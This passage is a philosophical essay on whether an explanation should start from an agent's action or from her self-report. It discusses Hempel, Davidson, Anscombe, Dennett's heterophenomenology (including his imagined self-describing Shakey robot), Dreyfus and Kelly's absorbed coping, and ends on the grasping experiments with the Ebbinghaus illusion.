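# Explaining what an agent did or what it says it did: skilled action, self-report and the reasoning of language models

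## The question and the terms it needs

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and what it takes to explain it. Someone explaining an action can usually draw on both the action itself and what the agent (the person acting) says about it. What agents say may not match what they did, because people can misremember, guess, or repeat what a teacher once told them. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation should start from the action or from the agent's account, and about what a good explanation must mention.

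Take a fielder in a ball game. The batter hits the ball high into the air, and the fielder turns, runs some thirty metres and catches it. A teammate asks how she did it. "I saw where it would land and ran there," she says. At least four things in this story call for explanation, and each goes with a question of its own:

- The catch. Why did the ball end up in her glove and not on the grass?
- The way she ran. Why did she take that path, speeding up and slowing down where she did?
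- Her belief about how she ran. Why does she think that she saw the landing place first and then went to it?
- Her utterance. Why did she say so, in those words, to that person?

An answer to one of these questions may not answer another. If the wind dropped at the right moment, that helps explain the catch but not what she told her teammate. Explaining the run is not enough to explain the catch, because the same run would have ended in a miss if the ball had bounced out of her glove. She might also say the sentence without believing it, because that is the quickest way to end the conversation, or believe it and keep quiet.

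Her sentence is a report, which here means something an agent says, during or after an action, about what she did, how she did it or why. Most of this document is about reports of how. We need experiments to find out whether fielders see where a ball will land before they run, however confident she is.

### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science use two terms that help keep such questions apart. The explanandum is what someone wants to explain, and the explanans is what they cite to explain it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanans here consists of laws about how glass and mercury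 behave when heated, and the fact that this thermometer went into hot water. The explanandum, the mercury's brief drop and later rise, follows logically from them.

Hempel and Oppenheim used "explanandum" for the sentence that describes a phenomenon, not for the phenomenon itself. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, later let the word cover both. The looser use does no harm as long as we remember the point of the strict one, which is that we explain particular facts about an event rather than the whole event. Explaining why the mercury in a glass tube dropped before it rose requires different premises from explaining why it rose as far as it did, even though both happened in the same minute.

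Hempel and Oppenheim also required that the explanans contain general laws and that every sentence in it be true. Explanations of human behaviour fit the demand for laws badly. Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that nobody could yet state precisely the regularities in how people protect their money, so they called the newspapers' explanation of a fall in cotton prices incomplete. The demand for truth has held up much better. They argued that when evidence turns against an explanation that once looked well supported, people say it was never correct, not that it has stopped being correct.

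### Actions and their descriptions

Some of what a body does is action and some is mere movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with the example of a person's head, which may move because she moves it or because something else does. If she moves it, she may be nodding in agreement or shaking off an insect. The fielder's arm, likewise, may go up because she raises it or because she has tripped. Much behaviour falls between the clear cases because it has a purpose but little thought behind it, as when a spider directs its legs across a table or someone's fingers loosen a sweet wrapper without her noticing. The small adjustments in a running fielder's stride are hard to place, and philosophers who write about skill disagree about them.

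A single action can also be described in many ways. In the best-known example, from Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. He intentionally flipped the switch and lit the room, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler. So an action is intentional only under a description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. Likewise, the fielder's run is intentional as "catching the ball" but not as "wearing out the turf".

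An agent's knowledge of her action divides along the same lines. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped much of this field, imagined a man sawing a plank, in a passage that appears in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Anscombe distinguished this from the simpler ignorance of a man who doesn't notice the squeak of his saw and so misses one part of what he is doing. Sawing the oak plank is the same action as sawing this plank, so he knows the whole of his action under one description but not under another.

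The same could be true of the fielder. She may know that she is running to catch the ball without knowing that she is running along a slight curve or that she slows down halfway. She may know what she is doing under a different description from the one a scientist would need to explain how the catch works, and there need be no second, hidden activity that she missed.

Anscombe and Davidson held that when a person does one thing by doing another, there is only one act. On that view, the running and the catching are a single action. Jennifer Hornsby prefers to say that different descriptions of an action pick out different things the person did, so flipping the switch and turning on the light are different things Mary did. The dispute makes little difference to explanation. Whether there was one action or several, the fact that the fielder ran towards the fence and the fact that she ran along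 a curve are separate things to explain, and someone can explain one without being able to explain the other.

### An agent's reason and a reason why

"Reason" is the most troublesome word in this subject. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, starts from an engine that fails because of faulty construction. The faulty construction is a reason why the engine failed, but it does not count in favour of the failure, and the engine did not act on it. A "reason why" is anything that explains what happened, whether or not an agent acted in the light of it. When Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over, she sees the end of the meeting as counting in favour of leaving. It is the agent's reason, meaning the consideration in the light of which she acted.

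An agent's reason may be one of the reasons why she acted, but there are usually many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Jess, who goes to the hospital. One can explain her visit by her goal (to reassure her father), by her habits (she goes every Tuesday), by her character (she is a dutiful daughter), or by the fact that her father was in intensive care. All four make her visit intelligible, but only the last cites a consideration on which she acted. Similarly, the fielder's reason for running to the fence was that the ball was coming down there. She also ran there because she is competitive, though her competitiveness was not a consideration on which she acted, and she got there because her coach had moved her back a few steps before the hit.

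Neither kind of reason settles whether the action was a good idea. Philosophers call the considerations that actually favour an action "normative reasons", and these raise separate problems. The phrase "motivating reason" is also common in the literature and has two uses. As Hieronymi points out, Jonathan Dancy uses it for what the agent took to favour acting, while Michael Smith uses it for the psychological facts that explain what she did. Two philosophers can therefore seem to disagree about motivating reasons when they are talking about different things.

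### What to explain, and what to cite

These terms let us separate two disputes that people easily confuse. The first, about the explanandum, is whether an inquirer should explain the fielder's report or her action. The second is about the explanans. If the inquirer should explain the action, must the explanation cite what the fielder believed, or can it cite the facts she acted on?

The dispute over what to cite is the older and more technical one. Davidson held that two mental states together explain and cause an action: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The view that reasons are mental states, or facts about them, is called "psychologism". Cases of error give it much of its appeal. Suppose that Erin leaves a meeting because she mistakenly thinks it is over. The end of the meeting cannot explain her leaving, because the meeting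 did not end. Her belief that it had ended apparently does. And if her belief explains her leaving when she is wrong, it is tempting to say that it also does when she is right.

Opponents reply that this misplaces the agent's attention. Erin was thinking about the meeting, not her own mind. Hieronymi argues that if beliefs themselves counted in favour of acting, then correcting our beliefs would, absurdly, not give us any better information about what we have reason to do. Maria Alvarez argues that reasons for acting are facts, and rejects both psychologism and the compromise on which some reasons are facts and others are false beliefs. Dancy at first went further. In 2000 he held that even a falsehood can explain an action. On that view, Erin left because the meeting was over, even though it was not. Few could accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that he had given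 it up by 2014. He now says that the explanation is that the agent did it for that reason, which can be true even when the reason itself is false.

Distinguishing the agent's reason from the reason why she acted resolves much of the disagreement. Erin's own reason can be something about the meeting, while the reason why she left is a fact about what she believed. It remains open whether an explanation must mention the agent's belief when that belief is true. Dancy suggests that the agent must know or believe a fact for it to explain her action, but that her knowing or believing it is not part of the explanation.

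Whether to explain the action or the report is a separate question. The two disputes look alike because the word "belief" is prominent in both, but the beliefs are different. Psychologists (in this sense) want to cite beliefs about the world, such as that the meeting is over or that the ball is coming down by the fence. The belief behind the fielder's report is about herself and how she ran. Her belief about the ball might have helped to bring her to the fence, but her belief about how she ran may not have existed until her teammate asked.

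A person can also combine the answers in any way. Davidson and Dancy both wanted to explain actions but disagreed about what to cite. The same disagreement arises when someone wants to explain the report, since speaking is itself an action. They could say that the fielder answered because her teammate had asked, or because she believed that he had.

### When the report is false

Suppose the fielder's statement is false. She did not see where the ball would land, and she reached it in some other way that she cannot describe. She still answered her teammate honestly. Perhaps coaches have told her since childhood that fielders catch balls by seeing where they will land. She may also picture the spot where she ended up when she thinks back, and mistake it for something she had in view from the start. If all this is true, it could fully explain why she believes her statement and why she made it,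 without explaining how she reached the ball.

A full account of how her eyes and legs brought her to the ball might also fail to explain why she describes the run as she does. This gap is easy to overlook when her report is true, because the same fact explains both the action and the report. If she saw where the ball would land, that explains why she ran there and, with the help of memory, why she says so.

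Erin acted on her false belief, so we can explain her leaving by citing that belief in place of the missing fact. This treatment does not carry over to the fielder, because her false belief is about an action and she may have formed it on the walk back. Anyone who wants to use it to explain the catch has to show that she already had it while she was running and that it affected where she went.

Four positions on cases like hers have shaped the discussion. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) proposes a method for studying conscious experience in general, which starts from what people say and explains why they believe it, without assuming that it is true. In *Heterophenomenology*, Dreyfus and Kelly (2007) reply that a person absorbed in skilled activity has no beliefs about it for this method to record. John McDowell holds that the agent's reasons are at work in the skilled action itself,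 whether or not she stops to think about them. Others maintain that "why did she do it?" combines several questions, since explaining her act, for example, differs from explaining why her body moved as it did.

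## The view that the report is to be explained first

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, called his method heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone other than oneself. He used "phenomenology" to mean a list of what a theory must explain, which researchers make before they have the theory. His list consists of a person's beliefs about her own experience.

The catalogue would include the fielder's belief that she saw where the ball would land and then ran there. The entry would be the same whether she had done so or had picked up the idea afterwards.

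### From sounds to beliefs

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett starts with a recording of the sounds a subject makes, which three stenographers independently turn into text. Even this takes some interpretation. A stenographer who hears "from reft to light" will write "from left to right", probably without noticing, because she knows English and can guess what someone in that situation would want to say.

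The experimenter then reads the text as a series of speech acts, such as assertions, questions and corrections. To do so she has to treat the speaker as a rational agent who has beliefs and desires and says things for reasons. Dennett calls this the "intentional stance". People often have reasons to say what they don't believe, for instance to please the person asking, so experimenters try to remove those reasons. They tell subjects they want to hear whatever the subjects believe, they hide what they hope to hear, and they ask again when an answer is unclear. They can also agree with a subject beforehand that pressing a button will mean "the two figures look superimposed to me now". The press then counts as an assertion, and the experimenter can time it much more precisely than a sentence.

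Together, these beliefs make up what Dennett calls the subject's heterophenomenological world. He compares it to the world of a novel. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and was cleverer than Watson without supposing that either man existed, and nobody asks how Conan Doyle knew the colour of Holmes's armchair. Similarly, the experimenter accepts the subject's word about what her world contains and postpones the question of how that world relates to what happens in her brain.

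Dennett's comparison with fiction can sound dismissive, but another of his analogies shows its purpose better. Anthropologists visit a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. They write down everything the believers tell them, including their disagreement about whether his eyes are blue or brown, without converting or arguing. If they later met a blue-eyed man who heals the sick and swings through the trees, they could reasonably conclude that he is the source of the stories, even though, unlike the god, he can't fly. If they found nobody like him, they would have to explain the stories in some other way. In both cases they need an accurate record of the tribe's beliefs to know what to look for.

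Dennett admits that this reserve makes for strange conversations. If someone ran into the laboratory to warn of a fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that she believes the building is on fire, and then ask her what that is like. Dennett accepts this strangeness for the sake of keeping an open mind. The reserve is also temporary, because researchers may eventually reach a theory that shows the subject was right.

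### Why start with the belief

Dennett arranges the possible starting points in a series, in which each item is supposed to give rise to the next:

- conscious experiences themselves
- beliefs about these experiences
- verbal judgements that express those beliefs
- utterances

Researchers observe the utterances directly, interpret them as verbal judgements, and infer beliefs from those judgements. Dennett stops at the beliefs, and his argument for doing so depends on cases where a person's experiences differ from what they believe about them.

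A researcher who doesn't know at the outset whether someone's beliefs about her experience are true can safely begin by explaining the beliefs. If she believes she had an experience that she never had, the belief is the only thing to explain, and a researcher who had entered the experience itself in the catalogue would be trying to explain something that didn't happen. If she had an experience but doesn't believe she did, it is as hidden from her as it is from the researcher, and she can't tell anyone about it, so it can't go into the catalogue either. In the ordinary case, she had the experience and believes she did. The experience will then presumably turn up as part of the explanation of her belief, so the researcher loses nothing by starting with the belief.

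Dennett applies the same method to experiences that people say they cannot put into words. If a subject says that she cannot describe some of her beliefs about her experience, the researcher records that she believes this. A theory must then identify those beliefs and explain why she cannot describe them or, if she is wrong, explain why she thinks she cannot.

Dennett was answering the philosopher Joseph Levine, who had objected that a theory must account for conscious experiences themselves, not merely our verbal judgements about them. The objection has obvious force for pain, since someone with toothache wants to know why it hurts, and explaining why she believes it hurts doesn't seem to answer her question. Dennett replies by asking how anyone could list the experiences themselves before having a theory. Anything Levine put on his list would be something that somebody believed about an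 experience.

This reply is partly right, but "data" can mean either the evidence researchers have or what they want to explain. A seismologist's evidence is the traces on her instruments, but she wants to explain the earthquake. Dennett shows that beliefs about experience come first as evidence, but it doesn't follow that a finished theory has to explain only those beliefs. Levine's demand was about what the theory must explain.

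Dennett illustrates this with masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen and covers it almost at once with a blank or patterned rectangle, the mask. The subject then completes a word beginning with "fri". People shown "scared" tend to write "fright", and people shown "cold" tend to write "frigid", yet both groups sincerely say they saw no word before the rectangle. They may have been conscious of the word for an instant and forgotten it because of the mask, or they may have taken in its meaning without ever being conscious of it. A subject cannot tell from her experience which of these happened, so heterophenomenology leaves the hidden word out of her world and the question open.

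Dennett thinks that science might later settle whether subjects were conscious of a masked stimulus and forgot it. Suppose that, everywhere else researchers have looked, people can make a certain kind of discrimination only when they are conscious of what they are discriminating. If subjects then make that same discrimination with a masked stimulus, there is fairly good reason to say that they were conscious of it and forgot. They would learn this about themselves from the theory. So the science may eventually include an experience that is missing from a subject's beliefs, even though the catalogue at the start can't include it.

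In *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science*, Shannon Vallor (2008) objects to the role the theory plays here. Drawing on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, she argues that a science could identify real conscious states only by relying on the evidence that Dennett treats as fiction, and that his method is therefore incoherent. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, because Dennett suspends belief in the reports without discarding them, and a later theory may endorse them. But he concedes part of her point. He says that any theory of which perceptions are conscious has to fit our everyday assumptions about what we are conscious of, and that a theory on which nobody is ever conscious of sounds would rightly be dismissed as ridiculous. If these assumptions can rule out a theory, the theorist must already give them some credence.

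Other critics say that working scientists aren't neutral. Alvin Goldman pointed out that researchers rely heavily on what subjects believe about their own experience. David Chalmers preferred what Max Velmans had called "critical phenomenology", the policy of accepting reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged Chalmers and Velmans to describe an experiment that this policy would allow and heterophenomenology would forbid. Chalmers granted that the two views can accommodate the same experiments but said they differ in how to interpret the results. At least for researchers who plan to check the reports anyway, that leaves a fairly small disagreement about what to assume until they do.

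The psychologist Anthony Jack complained to Dennett that heterophenomenology was defined so broadly that everything conforms to it, and asked what would violate it. Dennett answered that a scientist would violate it by using herself as her only subject and publishing what she found by introspection. He did not think that anyone working on consciousness defended this. *A philosophical critique of heterophenomenology* goes further, arguing that Dennett's appeal to standard scientific practice equivocates on the word "heterophenomenology". Most psychologists practise it if the word means only that researchers test what their subjects tell them, but it is much less clear that they also regard their subjects' experiences as theorists' fictions until proven otherwise.

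### Rotating an image

Dennett's best evidence that scientists do suspend judgement comes from research on mental imagery. Roger Shepard and his students showed people pairs of line drawings and asked them to press one button if the drawings showed the same object from different angles, and another if they showed different objects. Most people said they solved the problem by turning one of the figures in their mind's eye. The time they took rose linearly with the angle between the two figures, and practised subjects seemed to turn their images at roughly 60 degrees per second. Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon proposed explanations of the timing that involved no turning image, and the dispute went on for decades. As Dennett says, the experiments would have been pointless if researchers had taken their subjects' word.

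He later set out five ways to take a person's statement that she is rotating a mental image:

- It is babble and expresses no belief at all.
- It is a lie.
- It is an unwitting fiction. She believes it, but nothing that happens in her corresponds to it.
- It is true if one reads it loosely. Something in her brain works enough like a turning picture to justify the description, though no picture turns.
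- It is true of another realm. A real image turns, but in a mental space separate from anything in the brain.

Two of these are easy to rule out in a well-run experiment. As Dennett points out, a random string of words could almost never be interpreted coherently, so people who talk sensibly about their images aren't babbling. They also have little reason to lie once the experimenter has removed the usual motives. The separate mental realm is harder to rule out. Whatever researchers find in the brain, someone can always insist that the real images are something else that accompanies it. Similarly, a believer who met the man in the trees could claim that the true Feenoman exists alongside him.

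That leaves the choice between an unwitting fiction and a loose truth, which depends partly on evidence and partly on how much looseness one allows. Dennett gives the example of a shaman who says that demons inhabit his patient, when what he calls demons turn out to be bacteria. Whether the shaman was right is as much something we decide as something we discover. But computer users talk about moving files into folders, and nobody corrects them. Dennett thought that research on imagery had shown that people's claims about their mental images were not utterly false, which makes those claims more like the computer users' than the shaman's.

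### Shakey

Knowing how the speaker worked inside would make it easier to choose among these readings, so Dennett turns to Shakey, a robot that Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and their colleagues built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer elsewhere. It moved around a few rooms that contained boxes, pyramids, ramps and platforms. If someone typed an instruction to push a box off a platform, Shakey would find the box, push a ramp into place, roll up the ramp and push the box off.

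To do this, Shakey had to tell boxes from pyramids, and Dennett gives a simplified account of how it did so. Each camera picture reached the computer as a long string of zeros and ones, standing for dark and light points. If the picture is 100 points wide, a vertical edge shows up as a change from zeros to ones that recurs every 100 digits. The program searched for such patterns and marked the edges to reduce the picture to a line drawing. Then it classified the corners by shape. Three lines meeting in a Y showed that the object was a box, because a pyramid has no such corner from any angle.

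Observers could watch the process on a monitor, where a grainy picture of a box sharpened and white lines appeared around its edges. But the computer worked only on the digits, so Shakey sorted boxes just as well with the monitor unplugged.

The real Shakey couldn't discuss any of this. Dennett imagines giving it an ability to converse like that of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that moved imaginary blocks and answered questions about what it was doing and why. If someone asked this Shakey how it tells boxes from pyramids, it could describe its search through the digits. It could also say that it draws white lines around the edges in its mind's eye and then looks at the corners, or that it doesn't know and some things just look boxy. Dennett regards all three answers as true in their way, at different levels of detail. The answer about white lines is loosely true because, although the computer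 contains no picture to draw on, what it does with the digits matches the drawing on the monitor step by step.

The designers could also have tricked people by making Shakey say that it uses its camera to carve a shape out of mental clay, then checks whether a little man can sit on top without falling off. This answer is false even on the most generous reading. Shakey would be confabulating, which means giving a false account of its own workings without being aware that it made the account up. Dennett thinks people sometimes do the same. They fill gaps, guess, and mistake their theories for observations, and they don't notice because they can't observe the processes that produce their statements.

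Shakey sorts boxes in exactly the same way in all these versions. Only its answers differ, because the designers have connected its speech to its vision in different ways or not at all. Someone who wants to know why Shakey talks about white lines has to study that connection, but can ignore its speech when explaining how it recognises a box. The fielder's case has the same structure, except that nobody has the design plans for a fielder. Dennett's example is also partly imaginary. He later acknowledged that he had skipped the question of how to make such a robot's answers depend on its visual processing, though he saw no obstacle in principle.

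### Does an utterance show a belief?

When the imaginary Shakey says that it processes images, Dennett takes this as an expression of Shakey's belief. In *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects to this step even for people. Dennett presents the move from utterance to belief as prior to theory, but Piccinini replies that "belief" is itself a theoretical term in a science of the mind. When his daughter says at the table that she isn't hungry, he rarely concludes that she believes this. He concludes that she isn't hungry or that she doesn't like the food, depending on what else he knows. He would let researchers infer from a report whatever mental state the total evidence supports, whether a belief, a desire or an experience.

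Piccinini also says that he knows of no passage in which Dennett explains how to tell honest utterances from misleading ones. The precautions in *Consciousness Explained* against subjects who want to please partly answer this, but they don't answer the main objection, which is about what a belief is. In a thin sense, a person believes whatever she sincerely says she believes. In a thick sense, a belief is a state that occurs in her head, and she can sincerely assert something without being in that state. Piccinini thinks that scientists of the mind are looking for beliefs in the thick sense.

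Dennett openly prefers a thinner notion of belief. For him, attributing a belief to someone means describing her complex state of mind in a useful way, much as "horsepower" describes an engine that has no horses in it. This notion is enough for cataloguing how things seem to her. If the fielder sincerely says that she saw the landing place first, she believes it in this thin sense, but a researcher who wanted to cite that belief as a cause of the catch would need a thicker notion.

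### How far the view reaches

Heterophenomenology is a starting point for studying consciousness. Getting from there to the claim that only the agent's belief has to be explained requires the further premise that there is nothing to explain in an experience or an action beyond what the person takes it to be.

Dennett comes close to accepting this about experience. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology Versus Critical Phenomenology*, connects the method with Dennett's view that "qualia", the felt qualities of redness or itchiness that people report, do not really exist. Dennett himself separates the two, saying that the method is neutral and compatible with many theories besides his own austere one. But his wording in *Consciousness Explained* is sometimes less neutral, as when he says that the completed catalogue portrays exactly what it is like to be the subject. Read literally, that rules out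 the unnoticed experiences that Levine's objection allows for. Some readers have also found it hard to see how, on this view, people could ever be wrong about their own experience, since a novelist can't be wrong about a world she has invented. Dennett answers that a subject has complete authority over how things seem to her but none over what is actually happening in her.

Dennett does not accept the premise for action, and his own examples count against it. The person who writes "fright" has no belief about the hidden word, so a researcher who explained only her beliefs could not explain why she didn't write "frigid". Dennett explains how Shakey recognises boxes before he has it say anything about recognising them. The intentional stance is also a way to explain and predict what agents do by citing what they believe and want. The full set of data for his science includes events in the subject's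 brain and surroundings as well as her beliefs.

A heterophenomenologist can therefore agree that the catch needs its own explanation, and would add only that the fielder's belief about it needs one too. Dreyfus and Kelly think even this view gives the report too much weight.

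## The view that absorbed skill involves no belief to report

Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Kelly work in the tradition that Husserl founded, which tries to describe experience as people live through it. Dreyfus used "absorbed coping" to mean skilled activity that people carry on without deliberating or paying attention to themselves. A fielder chasing a ball may be coping in this sense, and so may anyone who walks down a familiar staircase while talking. Dreyfus and Kelly say that an investigator who applies Dennett's method to such activity will credit people with beliefs they do not have and miss the experiences that guide what they do.

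### The runner and the streetcar

Phenomenologists had a problem of their own long before Dennett. Describing an experience seems to require reflecting on it, and reflecting may change it. Husserl came to accept this and proposed that the phenomenologist split into two selves, one absorbed in the world and the other looking on without taking part. Dreyfus and Kelly compare this to dancing while watching one's feet.

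Jean-Paul Sartre proposed a different technique. He wrote that when he runs after a streetcar, there is no "I" in his experience, only a streetcar that he has to catch. The "I" appears when he later remembers that he was trying to catch it. But he thought the run also leaves a second kind of memory, which he could consult without making it an object of reflection, by joining in a sort of conspiracy with it. Dreyfus and Kelly reasonably find the conspiracy metaphor unhelpful, and say that few phenomenologists now use either technique.

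Heterophenomenology seems to avoid the problem, because the runner can leave the reflecting to someone else. Suppose an investigator gives Sartre a microphone and asks him to say what he is experiencing as he runs. At first he pants that he is straining every muscle. She tells him to be more careful and to report only what he finds in his experience before he reflects on it. Eventually he just gasps "getting closer, getting closer". Dreyfus and Kelly accept the experiment up to this point. But when the investigator writes in her notebook that the subject believes he is getting closer, they think she has invented the belief.

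Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The runner says "getting closer" without reflecting on himself or on his experience.
2. The investigator's note says that he has a belief, and she means this literally. It isn't shorthand for "he said so".
3. The note therefore adds two things to what he said: an "I" who is having the experience, and a belief that this "I" holds.
4. She is entitled to add them only if she has some independent reason to think that "I believe" was already implicit in his words.
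5. She has no such reason.

Immanuel Kant held that it must be possible for the words "I think" to accompany everything that I represent to myself. If so, an "I" has some place in the runner's experience whether or not he reflects. Dreyfus and Kelly answer that nobody can assume this here, because the dispute is about whether reflection adds something that was not there before. They also cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that being able to imagine a doubt doesn't mean that we are in doubt. Similarly, an observer may easily imagine a belief behind the runner's words, but this is no evidence that the runner has it.

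### Expressing a belief and reporting one

Dennett can reply that the runner is expressing a belief, not reporting one. Someone who looks out of the window and says "there is a tree" expresses a belief, but she is talking about the tree, whereas if she says "I believe there is a tree", she is talking about herself. If she is in fact looking at painted scenery, the first statement is false and the second is true. A child can express a belief by saying "there's a tree" before she has learned the word "believe".

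On this account, the runner expresses a belief about the streetcar. "He believes" is the investigator's description of him, which she uses without suggesting that he was thinking about himself or his beliefs. Similarly, a biologist who writes that a swallow is migrating doesn't suggest that the swallow has the concept of migration.

I think this reply deals with most of the argument.

The note adds an "I" only if it records the runner as meaning "I believe the streetcar is getting closer", which is how Dreyfus and Kelly gloss it. They don't distinguish between three beliefs he might have: that the streetcar is getting closer, that he believes this, and that he is having an experience of it. Only the last two require him to think about himself, and Dreyfus and Kelly are right that the investigator has no evidence for those. But his gasping "getting closer" is good evidence that he believes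 the streetcar is getting closer.

Dennett does invite the confusion. In a passage that Dreyfus and Kelly quote, he says that the investigator catalogues what the subject believes about his own conscious experience. A belief about a streetcar is not a belief about an experience, so to include "getting closer" in the catalogue, the investigator would have to turn it into something like "it seems to me that the streetcar is getting closer", which the runner never said. Dennett also speaks more simply of the beliefs that subjects express. That wording avoids the problem, but it includes beliefs about streetcars and trees, so it is less obvious that the result is a catalogue of anyone's consciousness.

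*A Note on Heterophenomenology* quotes Marcin Milkowski, a defender of the method, who says that it applies only to what sincere subjects report in psychological research. Someone who agrees to press a button when two figures look superimposed knows that the question is about how they look. A man running down a street might therefore be the wrong subject. Milkowski's restriction suits a laboratory, but it limits what the method can tell us about skill. The investigator coached the runner to stop talking about himself because those comments might not have been part of the run.

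Piccinini suggests, including in *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010), that researchers need not appeal to beliefs at all. This fits the runner well. Researchers could treat "getting closer" as evidence of how he perceives the streetcar and leave open whether he has any beliefs about his perception. But this approach gives up some of Dennett's neutrality, because the 2010 paper also argues that researchers should stop suspending judgement and make the most plausible assumptions they can about what the reports reveal.

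### The floor beyond the door

Dreyfus and Kelly's other example is a man who walks confidently out of a room. An observer might explain this by saying that he wanted to leave, and believed that one leaves by the door and that the floor continued on the other side. If someone made him choose between a floor and a chasm, he would probably conclude that he had believed there was a floor. But Dreyfus and Kelly say that if we trained him to report his experience as he went, we would find that he gave no thought to the door or the floor. On their account, he simply responded to an invitation to go out and need not have had any beliefs.

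The man says nothing as he leaves, so he isn't expressing a belief about the floor either. Whether he has one depends on what a belief is. If it has to be a thought that passes through his mind, he has none. But a belief may instead be a disposition, a standing tendency to act and react in certain ways. A man who believes there is a floor outside will step through the door without looking, say "of course" if asked about it, and stop if a workman shouts that the boards are up. All of this can be true of him while he is thinking about lunch, just as a glass can be fragile while it sits safely on a shelf.

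Dennett's thin notion of belief is close to this view. In *Heterophenomenology Explained*, he calls beliefs theorists' fictions, like the Equator. So an observer can say that a man believes the floor is there without expecting to find a sentence about floors in his head.

Dreyfus and Kelly regard this as the second half of a conjuring trick. They say Dennett first converts all of a person's experience into beliefs and then declares that beliefs are fictions, which leaves the mind empty. But if beliefs only summarise what someone would do and say, then attributing one to the man adds nothing to his mind, and the complaint that Dennett puts too much into it loses its force. The separate complaint that Dennett empties the mind depends on whether anything was lost when he converted experience into belief.

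A dispositional theory therefore removes most of the disagreement about the door. Both sides can accept that the man didn't think about the floor and that he would have been astonished to find it missing. They may still disagree about whether to call this a belief, but that is largely a choice of words. Masís (2012), in *Phenomenological Skillful Coping*, sides with Dreyfus and Kelly and adds a point from Martin Heidegger: we notice a door as an object with properties only when it stops working as it should. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can agree with that too, since the man expected the door to open and a jammed handle makes him think about it.

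The theory explains less about how he walks. His belief in the floor helps explain why he didn't hesitate at the threshold, but not how his hand met the handle or why he shortened his stride. The fielder may also believe, in this sense, that the ball is coming down near the fence, but that belief alone doesn't explain what kept her on course. Dreyfus and Kelly think something else in her experience did.

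### The pull of a painting

Dreyfus and Kelly take the word "solicitation" from the Gestalt psychologists. To experience a solicitation is to feel immediately drawn to act in some way, without deciding to. People back away from someone who stands too close, step over an obstacle, or take an outstretched hand before they have considered whether to. Dreyfus and Kelly also use "affordance", the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an animal, but they define an affordance by how it is experienced. For Gibson, food is an affordance even for an animal that has just eaten, but on Dreyfus and Kelly's definition, someone who feels no pull towards the food is not experiencing one.

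In Dreyfus and Kelly's main example, an enormous picture catches the attention of a visitor walking along a museum wall. She is too close to take it in, and for a moment she may not know how to respond. Then she feels pushed to step back, and as she does, the picture comes into view and the tension eases. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that we perceive every object in this way. Each object has a best distance from which to see it, and we experience our actual distance as a tension that grows as we move away from that norm and shrinks as we move towards it. The norm is a matter of what feels right, not of morality. Dreyfus and Kelly add that the man chasing the streetcar feels the same kind of tension, which eases as he gains on it.

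They give several reasons why such an experience cannot be a belief. The best is that the visitor could believe she was too close to the picture and feel no need to do anything about it. She could even believe that the picture was soliciting her to step back, perhaps because a guide had told her so, and still feel no pull. Similarly, someone can believe that a joke is funny without being amused. Believing something is different from being moved by it, even on a dispositional theory of belief. Such a theory implies that someone who believes she is too close, and wants to see the picture, will tend to step back, but not that she will feel pushed.

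Dreyfus and Kelly also argue that a solicitation differs in structure from a belief, because beliefs represent how the world is, whereas a solicitation involves a sense of where one ought to be. This is less convincing, because people also have beliefs about what they ought to do. The visitor might believe that she ought to stand further back. The argument works only if she could hold that belief, too, without feeling drawn to move, which is the earlier point again.

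Finally, they say that solicitations disappear when we look for them. Someone who tries to work out the right distance for a conversation immediately loses her sense of it, and someone who closely watches her hand form a grip will change the grip. They conclude that a person cannot have the experience while believing that she is having it. But their examples are about attention, and a person can believe something without attending to it, as the man at the door shows. Whether attention destroys the pull is partly a question for experiments on skilled performers, but even if it does, belief may not.

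This last claim also makes it hard to see how Dreyfus and Kelly know about solicitations. They insist that the experiences are not completely inaccessible to those who have them, but they have already dismissed Sartre's special kind of memory. Presumably they remember being drawn back from large pictures and now believe that it happened. Dennett's investigator can record that belief like any other, just as he can if the visitor later says that the canvas seemed to push her away.

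So the method does not exclude solicitations as completely as they claim. Their complaint is still partly right because, as with the fielder, explaining what the visitor later believes might not explain her step. Dennett can accept this. He includes affordances among the things a model of the brain might have to represent, and he allows that the brain makes many discriminations that adjust behaviour without the person becoming conscious of them. He and his critics disagree about whether the visitor can be conscious of the pull without believing that she is.

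### The hand and the circles

Experiments on a visual illusion seem to offer a clearer case of action without belief. In the Titchener circles, also called the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of the same size lie side by side, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The disc among the small circles looks bigger. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale replaced the central discs with thin solid ones that people could pick up, and measured how far people opened finger and thumb while reaching for a disc. The opening depended largely on the disc's true size, even though the same people's choices showed that they saw the illusion.

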